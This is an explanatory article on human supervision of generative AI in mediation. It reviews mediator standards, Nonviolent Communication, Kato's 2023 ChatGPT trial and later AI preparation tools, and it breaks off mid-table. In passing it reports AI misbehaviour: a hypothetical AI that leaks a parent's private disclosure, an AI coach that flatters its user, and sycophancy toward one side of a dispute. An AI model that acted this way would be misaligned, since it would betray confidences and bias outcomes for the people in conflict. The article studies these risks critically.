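# Human supervision of AI mediators: why trained facilitators should review generative AI before it works alone

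## Mediators, certified trainers and human supervision of AI

An AI mediator is a generative AI system that does some or all of the work of a mediator, a neutral third party who helps people in conflict reach their own agreement. It can reword a hostile message, help someone prepare for a difficult conversation, suggest a compromise or summarise a session. A human supervisor checks this work before it reaches the people in conflict, as it reaches them, or afterwards. One version of the idea comes from Nonviolent Communication (NVC), a method of speaking and listening that the American psychologist Marshall Rosenberg began to develop in the 1960s. In 2023 Takeshi Kato proposed that generative AI should assist certified NVC trainers before it mediates alone. Judging that proposal requires knowing what a mediator does, how that differs from a trainer's work, and how much a supervisor can see.

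### What a mediator does

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, define mediation as a process in which an impartial third party helps the parties communicate and negotiate, and promotes voluntary decisions. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, and traced their work from preparation through the session to the closing paperwork. Much of the work happens before the parties sit down together. In a private stage that practitioners call pre-mediation, the mediator speaks to each side alone, finds out whether both are willing and whether it is safe to go on, and explains what will happen.

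In the session, the parties set out their grievances. The mediator asks open questions, repeats back what each party has said, and looks for the interest behind each demand. In the textbook example, two people quarrel over an orange, but one wants the pulp and the other the rind, so cutting it in half serves neither very well. Thirteen of the 21 mediators also used caucuses, which are private meetings with one side during a mediation. There they can ask questions that a party would dodge in front of an opponent, such as whether he could pay the sum he has just offered.

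Self-determination, one of the three principles that govern mediation, means that the parties decide freely, and with enough information, how the process runs and how it ends. The three associations concede that no mediator can personally guarantee this. In its *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts adds that a family mediator must never press the parties to settle and must tell them that they may refuse any proposal, including the mediator's own. If taken seriously, this rule also covers a compromise proposed by an AI, which may be harder to refuse than a human's when it is fluent and the AI seems to have no stake in the matter.

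Neutrality, which both sets of standards call impartiality, means freedom from favouritism and bias, and a mediator who cannot be impartial has to withdraw. A neutral mediator can still take an active role. One mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed aimed to be "the thermostat, not the thermometer", setting the mood in the room rather than just registering it.

The mediator must keep everything they learn confidential unless the parties agree otherwise or the law requires disclosure. What a party says in a private session has extra protection, because the mediator may not pass it on, directly or indirectly, without that party's consent. Even a hint in a reworded message breaks this rule. Neither set of standards has the force of law until a court or regulator adopts it, but they are the closest the American profession has to a common set of rules.

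Mediation resembles several other jobs. A judge also hears both sides, but then imposes a decision. A facilitator runs a group conversation or workshop, which may not involve a dispute. Teachers explain material and correct mistakes, but a mediator who corrects the way one party speaks can seem to side with the other. Therapists treat a client's distress, whereas family mediators may not give therapy or legal advice under the 2025 standards. The three associations call it "problematic" to mix a mediator's role with another profession's, though a mediator may suggest that the parties try counselling or arbitration instead.

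The distinctions are less clear in practice. Some of the business and small-claims mediators interviewed steered parties towards outcomes more than the divorce and workplace mediators did, and mediators of all kinds try to calm people down. Still, the differences matter for Kato's proposal, because a certified NVC trainer is primarily a teacher and may not be trained in mediation.

### Nonviolent Communication, as formula and as intention

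Rosenberg broke a message into four components: an observation, a feeling, a need and a request. In *Nonviolent Communication and Artificial Intelligence*, Alan Seid gives a model sentence about a friend who has not been in touch. Such a sentence replaces a complaint like "You never call. You obviously don't care about me."

The speaker begins with what happened, in this case that there have been no calls or texts for a week. The speaker drops "never" because it is an exaggeration and "don't care" because it is a guess about someone else's mind. Next comes the feeling, which here is sadness. "I feel ignored" wouldn't work because it includes a claim about what the other person did. The need comes third, and NVC uses that word only for something every human being requires, such as safety, trust or, in this case, connection. Seid calls a phone call on Sunday evening a strategy, one of many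 ways to meet a need. His rule of thumb is that anything that names a particular person, place, action, time or object is probably a strategy. In his account, people's strategies can conflict but their needs never do. This idea links NVC to mediation and is close to the lesson of the orange.

The last part is a request that the other person can act on and can also decline. If the speaker will not accept a no, it is a demand. The full statement might now be: "I haven't had a call or a text from you this week, and I'm sad about it, because I need some connection. Would you tell me what got in the way?"

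Seid cheerfully admits that nobody talks like that. He calls the four-part sentence formal NVC and regards it as a classroom exercise that trains people to tell a fact from a judgment. In ordinary conversation it can get in the way of the connection it is supposed to create, and experienced practitioners drop the syntax and keep the attitude. A person can also produce all four parts correctly in order to win an argument or manipulate a partner, and Seid no longer considers this NVC. The Center for Nonviolent Communication, which Rosenberg founded in 1984, makes the same distinction. Its emblem for the method is the giraffe, chosen for its large heart, and it expects future trainers to explain the difference between "being Giraffe" and "doing Giraffe".

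Language models can easily produce the formula's wording, but the intention has to come from the speaker. A trainer who reads an AI's rewrite of an angry message can see whether "I feel" introduces a feeling or an accusation, but she would have to ask the sender whether he means it. His intention may matter little for de-escalation, since the recipient sees only the words and a civil message can calm a quarrel whatever its sender privately thinks. It matters more when two people have to live with an agreement.

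### What certification requires, and what it leaves out

The Center for Nonviolent Communication's *Certification Preparation Packet* (2016) requires candidates for trainer certification to complete at least 50 full days of training, normally over three to five years, and to learn from at least three certified trainers. Candidates keep a journal and a log of the training they give, and collect at least ten feedback forms from participants and ten from trainers or other colleagues. They must also have taught Nonviolent Communication as non-certified trainers for at least two years. The Center's *CNVC Certification Process Outline* also requires two years of teaching, but its *Introduction to the Certification Process* requires only one.

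The amount of training required for entry also varies. The 2016 packet requires ten days, while the Center's more recent *Explore our certification program* requires twenty and allows candidates to do 30 to 50 per cent of the training online, depending on their region and assessor.

An assessor then reads the candidate's portfolio and holds a preliminary meeting. The final assessment lasts one to three days. The candidate explains NVC concepts aloud and role-plays situations from family life, leading NVC groups and social change work. The assessor may also give unwelcome feedback to see how the candidate takes it. The assessor and candidate decide together whether the candidate is ready, and the Center for Nonviolent Communication tells assessors to look for "self-awareness rather than mastery". Certification lapses unless the trainer renews it every year, which normally requires an activity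 survey and a financial contribution but no new test of skill. The Center now counts more than 900 certified trainers in over 65 countries ("950+" elsewhere on the same page), up from a little over 450 in 2016.

American mediators qualify much faster. Most states that Plaintiff Magazine (2019) surveyed asked for 40 hours of training, though Ohio asked for 12 and Maine for 100. The New York State Unified Court System requires 24 hours of basic training, 16 hours of advanced training and recent experience with real cases (*Qualifications to Serve as a Court Neutral*). Maryland Courts advise newcomers to take a course of 40 to 50 hours, then observe and co-mediate at least two cases before they apply to a court's list (*Become a Mediator*). They also warn that a certificate of completion is not certification as a mediator. Certification itself may be based on an assessor's observation of the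 mediator's work or only on a review of her paperwork, according to a definition reported by RSI, which studies court mediation.

The Center counts six to eight hours as a day, so 50 days come to 300 to 400 hours, roughly eight to ten times the typical mediator's course. That ratio is a little misleading because the two kinds of training cover different things. New York's family mediators must take four hours of training on screening cases for violence between partners. The Center's lists of the concepts, processes and distinctions that a candidate should master don't include such screening, caucuses or drafting a settlement. A trainer has practised empathy and the language of needs far longer than most mediators have, but she may never have had to decide whether a frightened spouse should be in the room.

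Neither qualification tests whether a person can judge an AI's output. The Center's packet dates from 2016, before today's chatbots, and its assessment covers only how the candidate speaks, listens and teaches. Some of these skills should carry over to reviewing AI. Someone who has spent years separating observations from evaluations will probably notice when an AI's "neutral summary" contains a judgement. The packet even includes a form of review, since a candidate whose assessor cannot attend a workshop may send a video of 60 to 90 minutes with a critique of their own performance.

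But reviewing an AI also requires other habits. The reviewer has to compare each summary with what people said, because a language model can invent details in fluent prose. She has to look for sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts warrant, which in a dispute means flattering one side. She also has to keep checking after dozens of good drafts in a row. Years of NVC practice might or might not help with this, and an NVC certificate isn't evidence either way.

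Mediation bodies have begun to address the gap through written guidance. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts includes AI in its standard on technology, which says mediators should understand the limits of their tools, evaluate them regularly and obtain the parties' informed consent before using them. In April 2026 UMass Amherst (2026) announced guidance from two bodies in online dispute resolution to help mediators, arbitrators and judges decide when and how to use AI. Such guidance describes what mediators should be able to do, but it does not show that a particular mediator can do it.

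### How a prompt steers the AI

These systems are language models, which generate text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Seid compares this to the predictive text on a phone, only far more powerful. The comparison leaves out a later stage of training, in which developers adjust the model to follow instructions and answer helpfully. A prompt is the text that people give the model before it responds. For a mediation, it might describe a role ("you assist a neutral mediator"), set some rules, give an example or two of good rewording, and then include the parties' own messages. The same model behaves differently with different prompts. An instruction to rewrite a complaint in NVC will tend to produce the stiff classroom sentence, but also telling the model to keep the speaker's own words and add no feeling she has not mentioned will usually produce something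 plainer. A trainer who dislikes the result can change a line of the prompt and try again without retraining the model. However, a prompt does not guarantee how the model will behave. The same prompt can produce different wording on two occasions, the model may stop following a rule in a long conversation, and a change that improves one reply can spoil another that nobody has checked.

### Levels of supervision

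Human supervision of an AI mediator can mean very different arrangements. Suppose two separated parents are arguing about who collects their son on Sundays. The father has revealed in a private session that he expects to lose his job. The AI then writes a friendly message to the mother, suggesting that she be flexible because he is having a hard time at work. The tone is excellent, but the message breaks a confidence. This is a serious error, meaning an act that could harm a party or make an agreement unfair, as opposed to clumsy wording.

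With approval before sending, no AI message reaches the parties until a human has accepted or edited it. The mediator can strike out the clause about work, or throw the draft away, before the mother sees anything. Four of the mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed wanted something like this for agendas, with the AI writing a first version for them to refine. The mediator still has to remember that the father spoke in private, because the draft will not show this. Approval also cannot take back what someone has already typed into the system, so the parties have to consent before the first draft.

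Under live monitoring, the AI sends messages without prior approval while a human watches and can step in. The mediator reads each message at the same time as the mother. The mediator can interrupt, correct a false statement, or stop the session before the parents agree to anything based on it, but can't undo the disclosure of the father's job to the mother. Live monitoring therefore works reasonably well for errors that do harm gradually, such as a slow drift towards one side's position, but badly for disclosures and insults, which do harm as soon as they are read.

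In later review, a human reads a transcript, or a sample of transcripts, hours or weeks after the session. She has time to think and can compare many cases, so she may spot a pattern that no one could see in a single conversation. But she can do little for the parents beyond telling them what went wrong and offering to reopen the agreement if both are willing. Her review mainly helps later families and the people who write the AI's prompt.

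This form of supervision also needs a record of the sessions, which is in tension with confidentiality. MWI's (2026) policy for ombuds, who hear complaints within organisations informally and off the record, bars AI note-taking tools from meetings with visitors on the ground that the records "fundamentally alter the nature of the ombuds role". Mediators have a different role, and many take notes, but under the three associations' standards they should not tell any non-participant, including an outside reviewer, how the parties behaved. The reviewer can read the sessions only if the parties have agreed, and some people will speak less openly once they have.

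When the AI works independently, it deals with the parties and no human routinely checks individual sessions. Someone may still review overall figures, or a case in which a party complains. Correcting an error therefore depends on a party noticing it, and in the example neither parent is likely to. The mother doesn't know that the remark about work came from a private session, and the father may never see the message.

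A service can mix these arrangements, for instance by letting the AI send appointment reminders unchecked while a mediator approves every proposal. The stricter arrangements take more work than they seem to. Garcia Ayala and colleagues expect AI agents to shift mediators' burdens rather than remove them, since someone has to oversee the agent, explain it to the parties and sometimes push back against it. A mediator who approves each message during a heated session does this on top of her ordinary work, while two people wait for an answer.

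## The 2023 trial that proposed supervised use first

Kato (2023) did not choose between these levels of supervision in *Generative AI trial for nonviolent communication mediation*. Most of the ten-page report describes a small test of ChatGPT, and his advice to start with certified trainers is one sentence near the end.

Kato, who works at the Hitachi Kyoto University Laboratory, wanted to help bring about what the philosopher Yasuo Deguchi calls a mixbiotic society, in which people with different values live closely together, accept that nobody can act entirely alone, and build solidarity on that. He thought NVC suited this aim but was too hard for most people to use without help. Until then, that help had come from skilled certified trainers, and he put their number at only a little over 800 worldwide. If an AI could do some of their work, the method could spread.

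In his report, he used "mediation" narrowly to mean modifying a sentence so that a complaint or a vague wish becomes good NVC.

### How the trial worked

For each of the four NVC components, Kato wrote a prompt that gave ChatGPT a role and three example sentences with model answers. He then entered five exercise sentences and rated each answer good, neutral or bad. He adapted the sentences from the reader exercises in Rosenberg's *Nonviolent Communication* (2015).

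Each of the four prompts instructed ChatGPT to rewrite a sentence as a particular component and to guess if information was missing. The prompt for requests also ruled out words like "should" and "must". The ratings are below, with some sentences shortened.

| Component | Sentence entered | ChatGPT's answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | John got angry with me yesterday for no reason | Set "for no reason" apart as an evaluation | Neutral |
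| Observation | My father is a good person | My father is a person | Good |
| Observation | Janice works too much | Janice works a lot | Good |
| Observation | My son often does not brush his teeth | Unchanged | Bad |
| Observation | Luke said yellow doesn't look good on me | Unchanged | Good |
| Feeling | I get frustrated when you leave papers on the floor | Added that the papers make the room messy | Good |
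| Feeling | It is unpleasant that you are late | Added that lateness disrupts plans | Good |
| Feeling | I feel I am misunderstood | Unchanged | Bad |
| Feeling | When you raise your voice, I am afraid | Unchanged | Good |
| Feeling | I am hurt by little things people say | Unchanged | Neutral |
| Need | I am thankful that you let me ride in your car | Added "because I needed transportation" | Good |
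| Need | I am disappointed that the work has not got further | I needed the work to make more progress | Good |
| Need | I am fed up with the meetings dragging on | Unchanged | Bad |
| Need | I am upset that my boss broke his promise, as I had weekend plans | I needed my boss to keep his promise | Neutral |
| Need | Those people do not respect law and order, and it is inexcusable | I need them to adhere to law and order | Good |
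| Request | I want you to understand me | Please try to understand me better | Bad |
| Request | Talk about one of my actions that you appreciate | Same request, more politely | Good |
| Request | I need you to stop drinking | Please consider stopping | Bad |
| Request | Please respect my privacy | I kindly request that you respect my privacy | Bad |
| Request | I would like you to cook dinner more often | I would be grateful if you cooked more often | Bad |

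Of the 20 answers, ten were good, three neutral and seven bad, with four of the bad ones among the requests. Kato gave ChatGPT a passing grade on observations, found it applicable to feelings and saw some promise in its handling of needs. Overall, he judged it not yet fit for practical use.

ChatGPT did succeed in some cases. It left Luke's remark about yellow alone, which was correct because a report of what someone said is an observation, even if the remark was rude. It picked out "too much" as the evaluative part of the complaint about Janice. It also noted that the sentence about the father described no actions that would show whether he was good.

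ChatGPT also made mistakes. It left "often" unchanged, although Rosenberg (2025), in *Observing Without Evaluating*, a chapter of the same book, treats the word as an evaluation and offers "Twice this week" instead. It accepted "misunderstood" as a feeling, but Rosenberg groups that word with "ignored" as a claim about other people. The speaker's actual feeling might be frustration or discouragement. ChatGPT even added a note that the sentence already expressed a feeling without any judgment. For someone learning NVC, that false assurance is probably worse than a clumsy rewrite. A similar note described "I am fed up with the meetings" as a statement of needs without feelings, when that sentence expresses a feeling and states no need.

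### Why the requests failed

One model answer in the requests prompt concerns students who want their principal to treat them fairly. The improved version asks him to let student representatives take part when he sets the rules. In the book, the students thought their principal was racist, and when they had asked him for fairness, he became defensive and denied ever having been unfair. Rosenberg helped them list 38 specific actions, including black student representation in decisions about the dress code, and the principal agreed to all of them. Kato's prompt includes the general request and the specific one but leaves out the conversation that led from one to the other.

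ChatGPT had no such conversation to draw on. The prompt told it to guess, but in the four requests that needed a concrete action, it only added politeness. "I kindly request that you respect my privacy" adds no information about what the other person should do. Rosenberg suggests asking the person to knock before entering an office. An AI that guessed at a specific action could have written the same request, and it would have seemed successful. But if the speaker was thinking of a partner who reads her messages, knocking would not have solved the problem, and her partner might not have understood why she was still upset.

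Wrong guesses do more harm in a request than in most other places, because the other person may agree to it or act on it. Even polite rewordings can change what a speaker is asking for. "I need you to stop drinking" became a request to consider stopping, which a husband could fulfill without drinking any less. Rosenberg would have changed the sentence too, into an invitation to discuss which needs the drinking meets and how else to meet them, but the speaker should be the one to make such a substantial change.

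Asking can also reveal that a speaker wants something different from what their first words suggest. One woman at a workshop told her husband to "let me be me". When she had to say what he should do, she admitted that she wanted him to smile and say that anything she did was okay. A father who asked his teenage son for "responsibility" realized under the same questioning that he meant obedience. An AI probably wouldn't have guessed either meaning, and the speakers probably wouldn't have accepted the guess if it had.

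Missing information also explains the three bad ratings outside the requests. Only the parent knows how many nights the boy went to bed without brushing his teeth, and only the speakers know what "misunderstood" feels like or which of their needs the long meetings leave unmet. Kato rightly concluded, at least for requests, that ChatGPT should ask for missing information. His own prompts were inconsistent. For observations, the instruction calls for a guess, but two of the three model answers below it are questions, such as "What actions did John take?" None of ChatGPT's twenty answers contained a question.

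In NVC, Rosenberg recommends guessing at another person's feelings and needs, as long as the guess is a question that the person can correct. He finds this safer than a bare "How are you feeling?", which can sound like a schoolteacher's examination. In the trial, ChatGPT wrote its guesses as finished sentences in the speaker's own voice, where nobody could correct them. A later Japanese prototype, *Empathetic LLM Dialogue System for Mitigating Emotional Conflicts through Nonviolent Communication*, instead asks users about all four components before a discussion, though its developers tested it in simulated conflicts.

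### How strict the ratings were

The exercises come from Rosenberg's book, so his own answers can be used to check the ratings, and several ratings look lenient. For the overworked Janice, Rosenberg suggests "spent more than sixty hours at the office this week". ChatGPT's "works a lot" got a good rating, although "a lot" is no more precise than "often", which got a bad one. For the good father, Rosenberg suggests saying that he has given a tenth of his salary to charity for 25 years, whereas ChatGPT's "My father is a person" is true of every father. Kato seems to have rewarded the note about missing actions, which is reasonable in a lesson but leaves the speaker with nothing worth saying.

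The reasons that ChatGPT supplied also earned good ratings, and they differ from those in the book. Rosenberg's speaker objects to papers on the floor because she wants the company's documents safe and accessible, while ChatGPT's speaker dislikes mess. In the book, lateness matters because the speaker wants a front-row seat. The book's grateful passenger had to get home before her children arrived, while ChatGPT's version, "I needed transportation," adds little to the fact that she needed the ride. The book's speakers are also invented, so their reasons are no truer than ChatGPT's, but the differences show that people can make the same complaint for many reasons. A colleague who thinks the speaker just dislikes mess may tidy the room but leave the confidential files on an open shelf.

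Three of the ten good ratings went to sentences that needed no repair: Luke's remark, the raised voice and the request for appreciation. Of the other seven, two are the vague observations about Janice and the father, three contain invented reasons, and the one about law and order still calls other people's behaviour inexcusable. The last, about disappointment over slow work, rewrites a sentence that Rosenberg accepts as it stands. This count is harsh, because Rosenberg offers his answers only as his own view and a guessed reason can help a speaker who is free to reject it. Even so, ten out of twenty overstates how well ChatGPT did.

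The report does not mention a second rater or a rating by a certified trainer. It gives no criteria beyond the three labels, does not specify which version of ChatGPT produced the answers, and shows only one answer per sentence.

The English version posted online also has the wrong table under the heading of requests. The table repeats the needs prompt, exercises and ratings, while the text below it discusses drinking, privacy and cooking, which the table doesn't include. A reader who relied on the table would count three good requests instead of one. The version in Kyoto University's repository, which has Japanese text but English prompts and answers, contains the correct table. In both versions, when discussing the observations, Kato praises the answer about John for pointing out missing information, but that answer points out none and is rated neutral. Kato presumably meant the answer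 about the father.

### What Kato recommended

Kato proposed seven improvements. Three would change the prompt by adding more examples with model answers, a fixed vocabulary for feelings and needs from the Center for Nonviolent Communication's inventory, and an instruction to ask when information is missing. Another is to tell ChatGPT what was wrong with a poor answer and have it try again. The remaining three depend on certified trainers, who would teach the AI to tell good answers from bad, work alongside it at events and workshops to find its weaknesses, and contribute any databases of training material they have collected.

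He describes several of these steps as ways for the AI to learn, although a correction typed into a conversation does not by itself change the underlying model. A fixed vocabulary might well have caught "misunderstood", but it could not have supplied a concrete request about privacy. The prompt changes would have been easy to test on the same twenty sentences, but the report includes no second run, so it gives no evidence that any of the seven steps works.

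Kato thinks it would be better at first to use generative AI to assist certified trainers and to prepare for and review events and workshops than to use it independently. In the longer run, he expects it to mediate many kinds of social conflict and support consensus-building online.

The Japanese words for preparing and reviewing in that sentence, *yoshū* and *fukushū*, normally refer to a student's study before and after a lesson. So a participant might practise with ChatGPT the evening before a workshop and go over the exercises with it the next day, quite possibly with no trainer watching. This kind of review is different from later review as a form of supervision. The risk is lower than in a live dispute, but a learner practising alone is the person most likely to believe a note that wrongly calls "misunderstood" a feeling.

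### The argument, premise by premise

Kato does not set out his reasoning in steps. Put explicitly, it runs roughly like this:

Premise 1: NVC can help people in conflict, but most people need help to use it.

Premise 2: Certified trainers provide that help, and there are too few of them.

Premise 3: Generative AI can do part of their work.

Premise 4: Generative AI makes too many mistakes to do that work alone.

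Premise 5: Certified trainers can notice and correct those mistakes.

Premise 6: With better prompts and trainers' corrections, AI will become good enough to mediate alone.

Conclusion: AI should first assist certified trainers and help people prepare for and review workshops, and should mediate independently only later.

The trial best supports the claim that ChatGPT was not ready to work alone in 2023. It gave seven bad answers out of twenty, a poor record given that the test used short textbook sentences and a lenient rater. Angry messages between real people are unlikely to be easier. Language models have improved enormously since then, so the figure is no guide to how often a current one would fail. The trial also provides no evidence on whether NVC works or whether trainers are scarce.

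The trial gives modest support to the idea that AI can do part of a trainer's work if that work is editing, but almost none if it is mediation, as the sentence about law and order shows. In the book, it comes from a meeting in Southern California where Rosenberg was mediating between landowners and migrant farm workers whose conflict had turned violent. He opened by asking both sides what they needed and what they wanted to request of each other. A farm worker shouted that the other side was racist, and a landowner shouted back about law and order. Kato gave ChatGPT only the landowner's half. Its answer, rated good, would have told the workers that their behaviour was inexcusable and that the landowner needed them to obey the law. A mediator in that room also has to deal with the charge of racism and decide whom to answer first, and even twenty perfect answers would not have shown that ChatGPT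 could do this.

Kato's conclusion depends on trainers being able to catch the AI's mistakes, though Kato never says outright that they can. They plausibly can catch mistakes in wording. When checking requests, however, a trainer knows no more than ChatGPT about what the speaker means by privacy. Her advantage is that she can ask the speaker and knows that she should. She loses most of that advantage if she sees only a draft on a screen and cannot contact the speaker.

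The trial provides no evidence for the forecast that AI will eventually be good enough to mediate alone. Yet the argument depends heavily on this forecast, because trainers are scarce and the proposal needs them to supervise the AI. If there are only about 800 trainers and each AI conversation needs one, the AI adds little reach unless it lets a trainer help more people in the same time. The report does not measure time. Supervision eases the shortage in the long run only if it becomes lighter or ends, and Kato names no test that the AI would have to pass first.

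Kato also did not compare supervised with unsupervised use. To do that, he would have had to give the same disputes to a trainer, to the AI, and to a trainer working with the AI, and count the serious errors that reached the parties in each case. His trial had an AI working alone and no parties. Still, when nobody knows how often a system fails, it is sensible to have someone check its work, and advice to begin that way needs less evidence than a claim that supervision improves results. But a rule of supervised use first would keep the AI out of places where no trainer is available, and by Kato's own count that must be most places.

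### What Kato did next

Kato's later work pursues the long-term goal but skips the stage with trainers. *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (Kato, Owa and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of software tools for public decisions, including a "consensus-building facilitator". Participants rank the policy options, mark the ones they could tolerate, and say how much they care about factors such as job creation. From these answers, the software proposes an option that everyone can accept if they widen their limits as little as possible, a compromise that changes people's rankings as little and as evenly as it can, and a new option that combines the elements they value most. During the discussion, an on-screen avatar can signal when agreement looks superficial.

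This differs considerably from NVC because it begins with ranked options, whereas an NVC trainer would begin with needs. The demonstration involves five imaginary stakeholder groups and concerns abandoned farmland and neglected forests in rural Japan. Kato and colleagues leave AI-powered facilitation for future work, citing a study Kato co-wrote on virtual discussions between language models. They do not cite the NVC trial or report any test with certified trainers. They plan field trials with local governments and cooperatives. Others have built new NVC tools, including *SpeakSoftly* (2026), which offers couples just-in-time help from a language model.

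## Preparing people and workshops with AI

Kato's advice is easiest to follow before a session, when nobody is waiting for a reply. The AI drafts an exercise or talks privately with one of the parties, and a trainer or mediator reads the result and can correct mistakes before the people in conflict meet. How well this protects them depends on what she can read. A trainer can read and edit a whole role-play, but a mediator who receives an AI's report on a private conversation sees only a summary, after the conversation has taken place.

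### Exercises, role-plays and agendas

Trainers who prepare materials with AI write less and check more. Komar, Heidelmann and Schaaff (2025), in *Generative AI in Training and Coaching*, interviewed five trainers and coaches in Germany who already used it, and one described going into "the reviewer mindset". The five saved time on research, learning objectives and first drafts. But one coach found that rewriting AI text in a personal style could take so long that writing without AI was sometimes better. Another interviewee liked how professional the AI's materials looked, though that polish probably makes errors easier for a reviewer to miss. Komar and colleagues did not measure the time saved or have anyone grade the materials.

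A lesson plan for law students shows more clearly what a reviewer has to fix. Dan Berstein asked RPS Coach, a version of ChatGPT that John Lande's Real Practice Systems Project developed for negotiation and mediation, to write a class on discriminatory wording in guidance for mediators. Mitchell Hamline's *Using John Lande's Real Practice Systems RPS Coach AI* presents the output unrevised so that students can criticise it while they do the exercise. Much of the plan is usable. Its four parts fill the promised two and a half to three hours, and in the last one a student plays a defensive author whom the others try to persuade.

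It also has three faults. The AI left a compliment to Berstein on his "excellent and timely" idea in the middle of the learning objectives. He had asked for an explanation of who created the coach, but the answer credits unnamed "dispute resolution expert(s)" and doesn't mention Lande. A proofreader would catch both of these, but it takes someone who has run a role-play to notice that the schedule leaves no time for the students to discuss it afterwards, only a memo to write at home. AI can also help check people's work. For example, Berstein's request thanks the AI for suggesting better wording for one of Lande's own checklists.

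Agendas are harder to review on paper. *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025) describes interviews that researchers at Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, held in early 2025 with 22 facilitators on six continents. The facilitators agreed that designing the process is most of the work. The design depends on the purpose, which may be to change relationships, collect ideas or reach a decision. An AI can write a tidy agenda for any of these in seconds, but somebody first has to ask the group which one it needs. Peacebuilders warned that committing a community to a fixed output can do damage, so an agenda that ends with a signed list of actions might be wrong for people who have only just agreed to talk.

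Many of the 22 also doubted that saving time was a benefit, because participants often need to do the hard thinking together. That objection applies mostly to the session itself. In a working paper on design workshops, based partly on ten interviews, Barna found that AI helped most with preparation and follow-up, and he advised keeping its live role small. He also suggested telling participants what the AI contributed and writing a short human reason beside each decision. Writing down these reasons is an easy way to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

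### Practising on an AI

In *A Simulation-Based Approach to Enhance Conflict Resolution through Non-Violent Communication*, Feijoo-Garcia, Cristancho and colleagues tested NVC in a classroom at Purdue University. They asked 70 undergraduates to act out a dispute in teams of four. In the scenario, a software team has built an algorithm to screen job applicants. Some members think it discriminates by zip code, and others want to meet the deadline. After a short lecture, a video and a written overview of NVC, one student in each team mediated while the rest argued. The researchers had given ChatGPT-4o the NVC framework, and it suggested questions to the mediator and reworded the other students' arguments. The whole exercise took one 75-minute class.

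In their written reflections, 48 of the 70 students reported more confidence in mediation, and 41 mentioned the need for more practice. One student found it instructive to see ChatGPT improve sentences that had already seemed nonviolent. Another noticed that ChatGPT's wording closely matched their own and couldn't tell whether they had mastered the method or the AI had added nothing, a question a trainer could have answered. A third complained that the group had no real dialogue about the issue.

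The study had no comparison group and did not test anyone's skill, so the lecture or the acting may have helped as much as the AI. After one short introduction to NVC, the students also knew too little to check ChatGPT's work reliably. Few of them would have objected if it had accepted "misunderstood" as a feeling, as it did in Kato's trial.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on a related skill, making a distressed person feel heard. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people each held three short text conversations with an AI that played someone in trouble, for example after losing a job. Among those who received personal feedback from an AI coach between conversations, 21.6 per cent improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0 per cent of those who watched two short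 coaching videos and 2.9 per cent of those who received no coaching. The last group practised just as much, so the difference came from the feedback. An AI graded the conversations, though human raters in a follow-up broadly agreed with it about which were more empathic.

Kumar and colleagues also found that how empathetic people thought they were was unrelated to how well they expressed empathy. This complicates Seid's preference for intention over wording, because a sincere person may still need help with the words.

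A chatbot may be the wrong tool for part of preparing for a difficult conversation. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) had 267 people prepare a request for a raise, a promotion or time off. Some used Trucey, an AI coach the researchers built on negotiation theory, some used ordinary ChatGPT, and some read a handbook on the same theory. The handbook raised the average score for psychological empowerment by 0.26, compared with 0.04 for each AI, and was rated easier to use than Trucey. Trucey reduced fear, however, while fear rose slightly among ChatGPT users.

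Interviewees said they could look back through the handbook at their own pace, whereas the AI's advice came piecemeal. In a later reflection in *AI-Mediated Negotiation*, Duddu, Parekh and colleagues (2026) summarize the lesson as "map before path, path before simulation". A trainer could apply this by first handing out a page on the four NVC components, then helping each person plan what to ask for, and bringing in the AI only for rehearsal.

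### How an AI prepares a party for mediation

Mediators prepare people too, when they have time, but many people still arrive at mediation without much preparation. Wissler and Hinshaw (2022), in *What Happens before the First Mediation Session?*, surveyed more than 1,000 mediators and found that 34 per cent skipped substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases. They warn against generalising about what is typical, because practice varies with the kind of case, who referred it and whether the parties have lawyers.

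In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) present a system they built to fill this gap. It interviews one party alone and then writes a report for the human mediator who will run the joint session. Its four modules run in a fixed order. They all use OpenAI's GPT-4o and differ only in their prompts.

The prediction module reads each message from the party, rates eleven things from 1 to 5 and gives a reason for each rating. Three of the ratings measure how much the party cares about each issue in dispute. Others cover frustration, trust in the mediator and the importance of the relationship. The dialogue module uses these guesses to help choose what to ask next.

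The dialogue module takes the party through eight phases. It builds rapport, explores what the party wants, and asks what matters most and where they could be flexible. It then asks how the others might see things, how the party handles disagreement, how ready they feel, and what relationship they want afterwards, before closing the conversation. Bergen and Kraus instructed it to write one to three sentences at a time, ask questions and offer no solutions.

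Their sample exchange shows how loosely a model can follow such instructions. When a user does not want to dust or vacuum, the AI calls this reasonable and recommends pairing that preference with a chore the user is willing to do. When the user worries about seeming lazy, the AI advises raising that worry openly with the roommates. Both replies are sensible, but they contain only advice and no questions.

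The critic module approves or rejects each message before it reaches the party. It rejects messages that are too long, repeat themselves or contain more than one question, and it checks that the conversation covers every issue. Finally, the report module condenses the transcript and the predictions into one page, with a profile of the party, their ranked preferences and communication style, and suggestions for the mediator.

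So no human approves the AI's messages to the party before they are sent, or monitors the conversation live. The critic is another copy of the same model. Human supervision begins with the report, which Bergen and Kraus intend a mediator to read before the joint session. They do not propose replacing the mediator with the system.

The AI also has no information about what the other parties want. It can therefore interview everyone at once without revealing one party's confidences to another, but it cannot identify possible trades. In the test dispute, one invented roommate prefers to clean the bathroom and another the kitchen. If the participant likes vacuuming, all three could do the chores they prefer, but only a mediator who has heard from all of them can see this.

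### What the two studies found

In the first study, 38 students imagined sharing a home with two fictional roommates and disagreeing about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared with the AI and 18 with a professional human mediator, in conversations of eight to ten minutes. They answered questions on a five-point scale before and after the conversations. For the second study, Bergen and Kraus revised the prompts and tested them on 22 other students.

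| Measure | AI, first study | Human mediator | AI, revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 to 3.47* | 3.09 to 3.73* | 3.00 to 3.41 |
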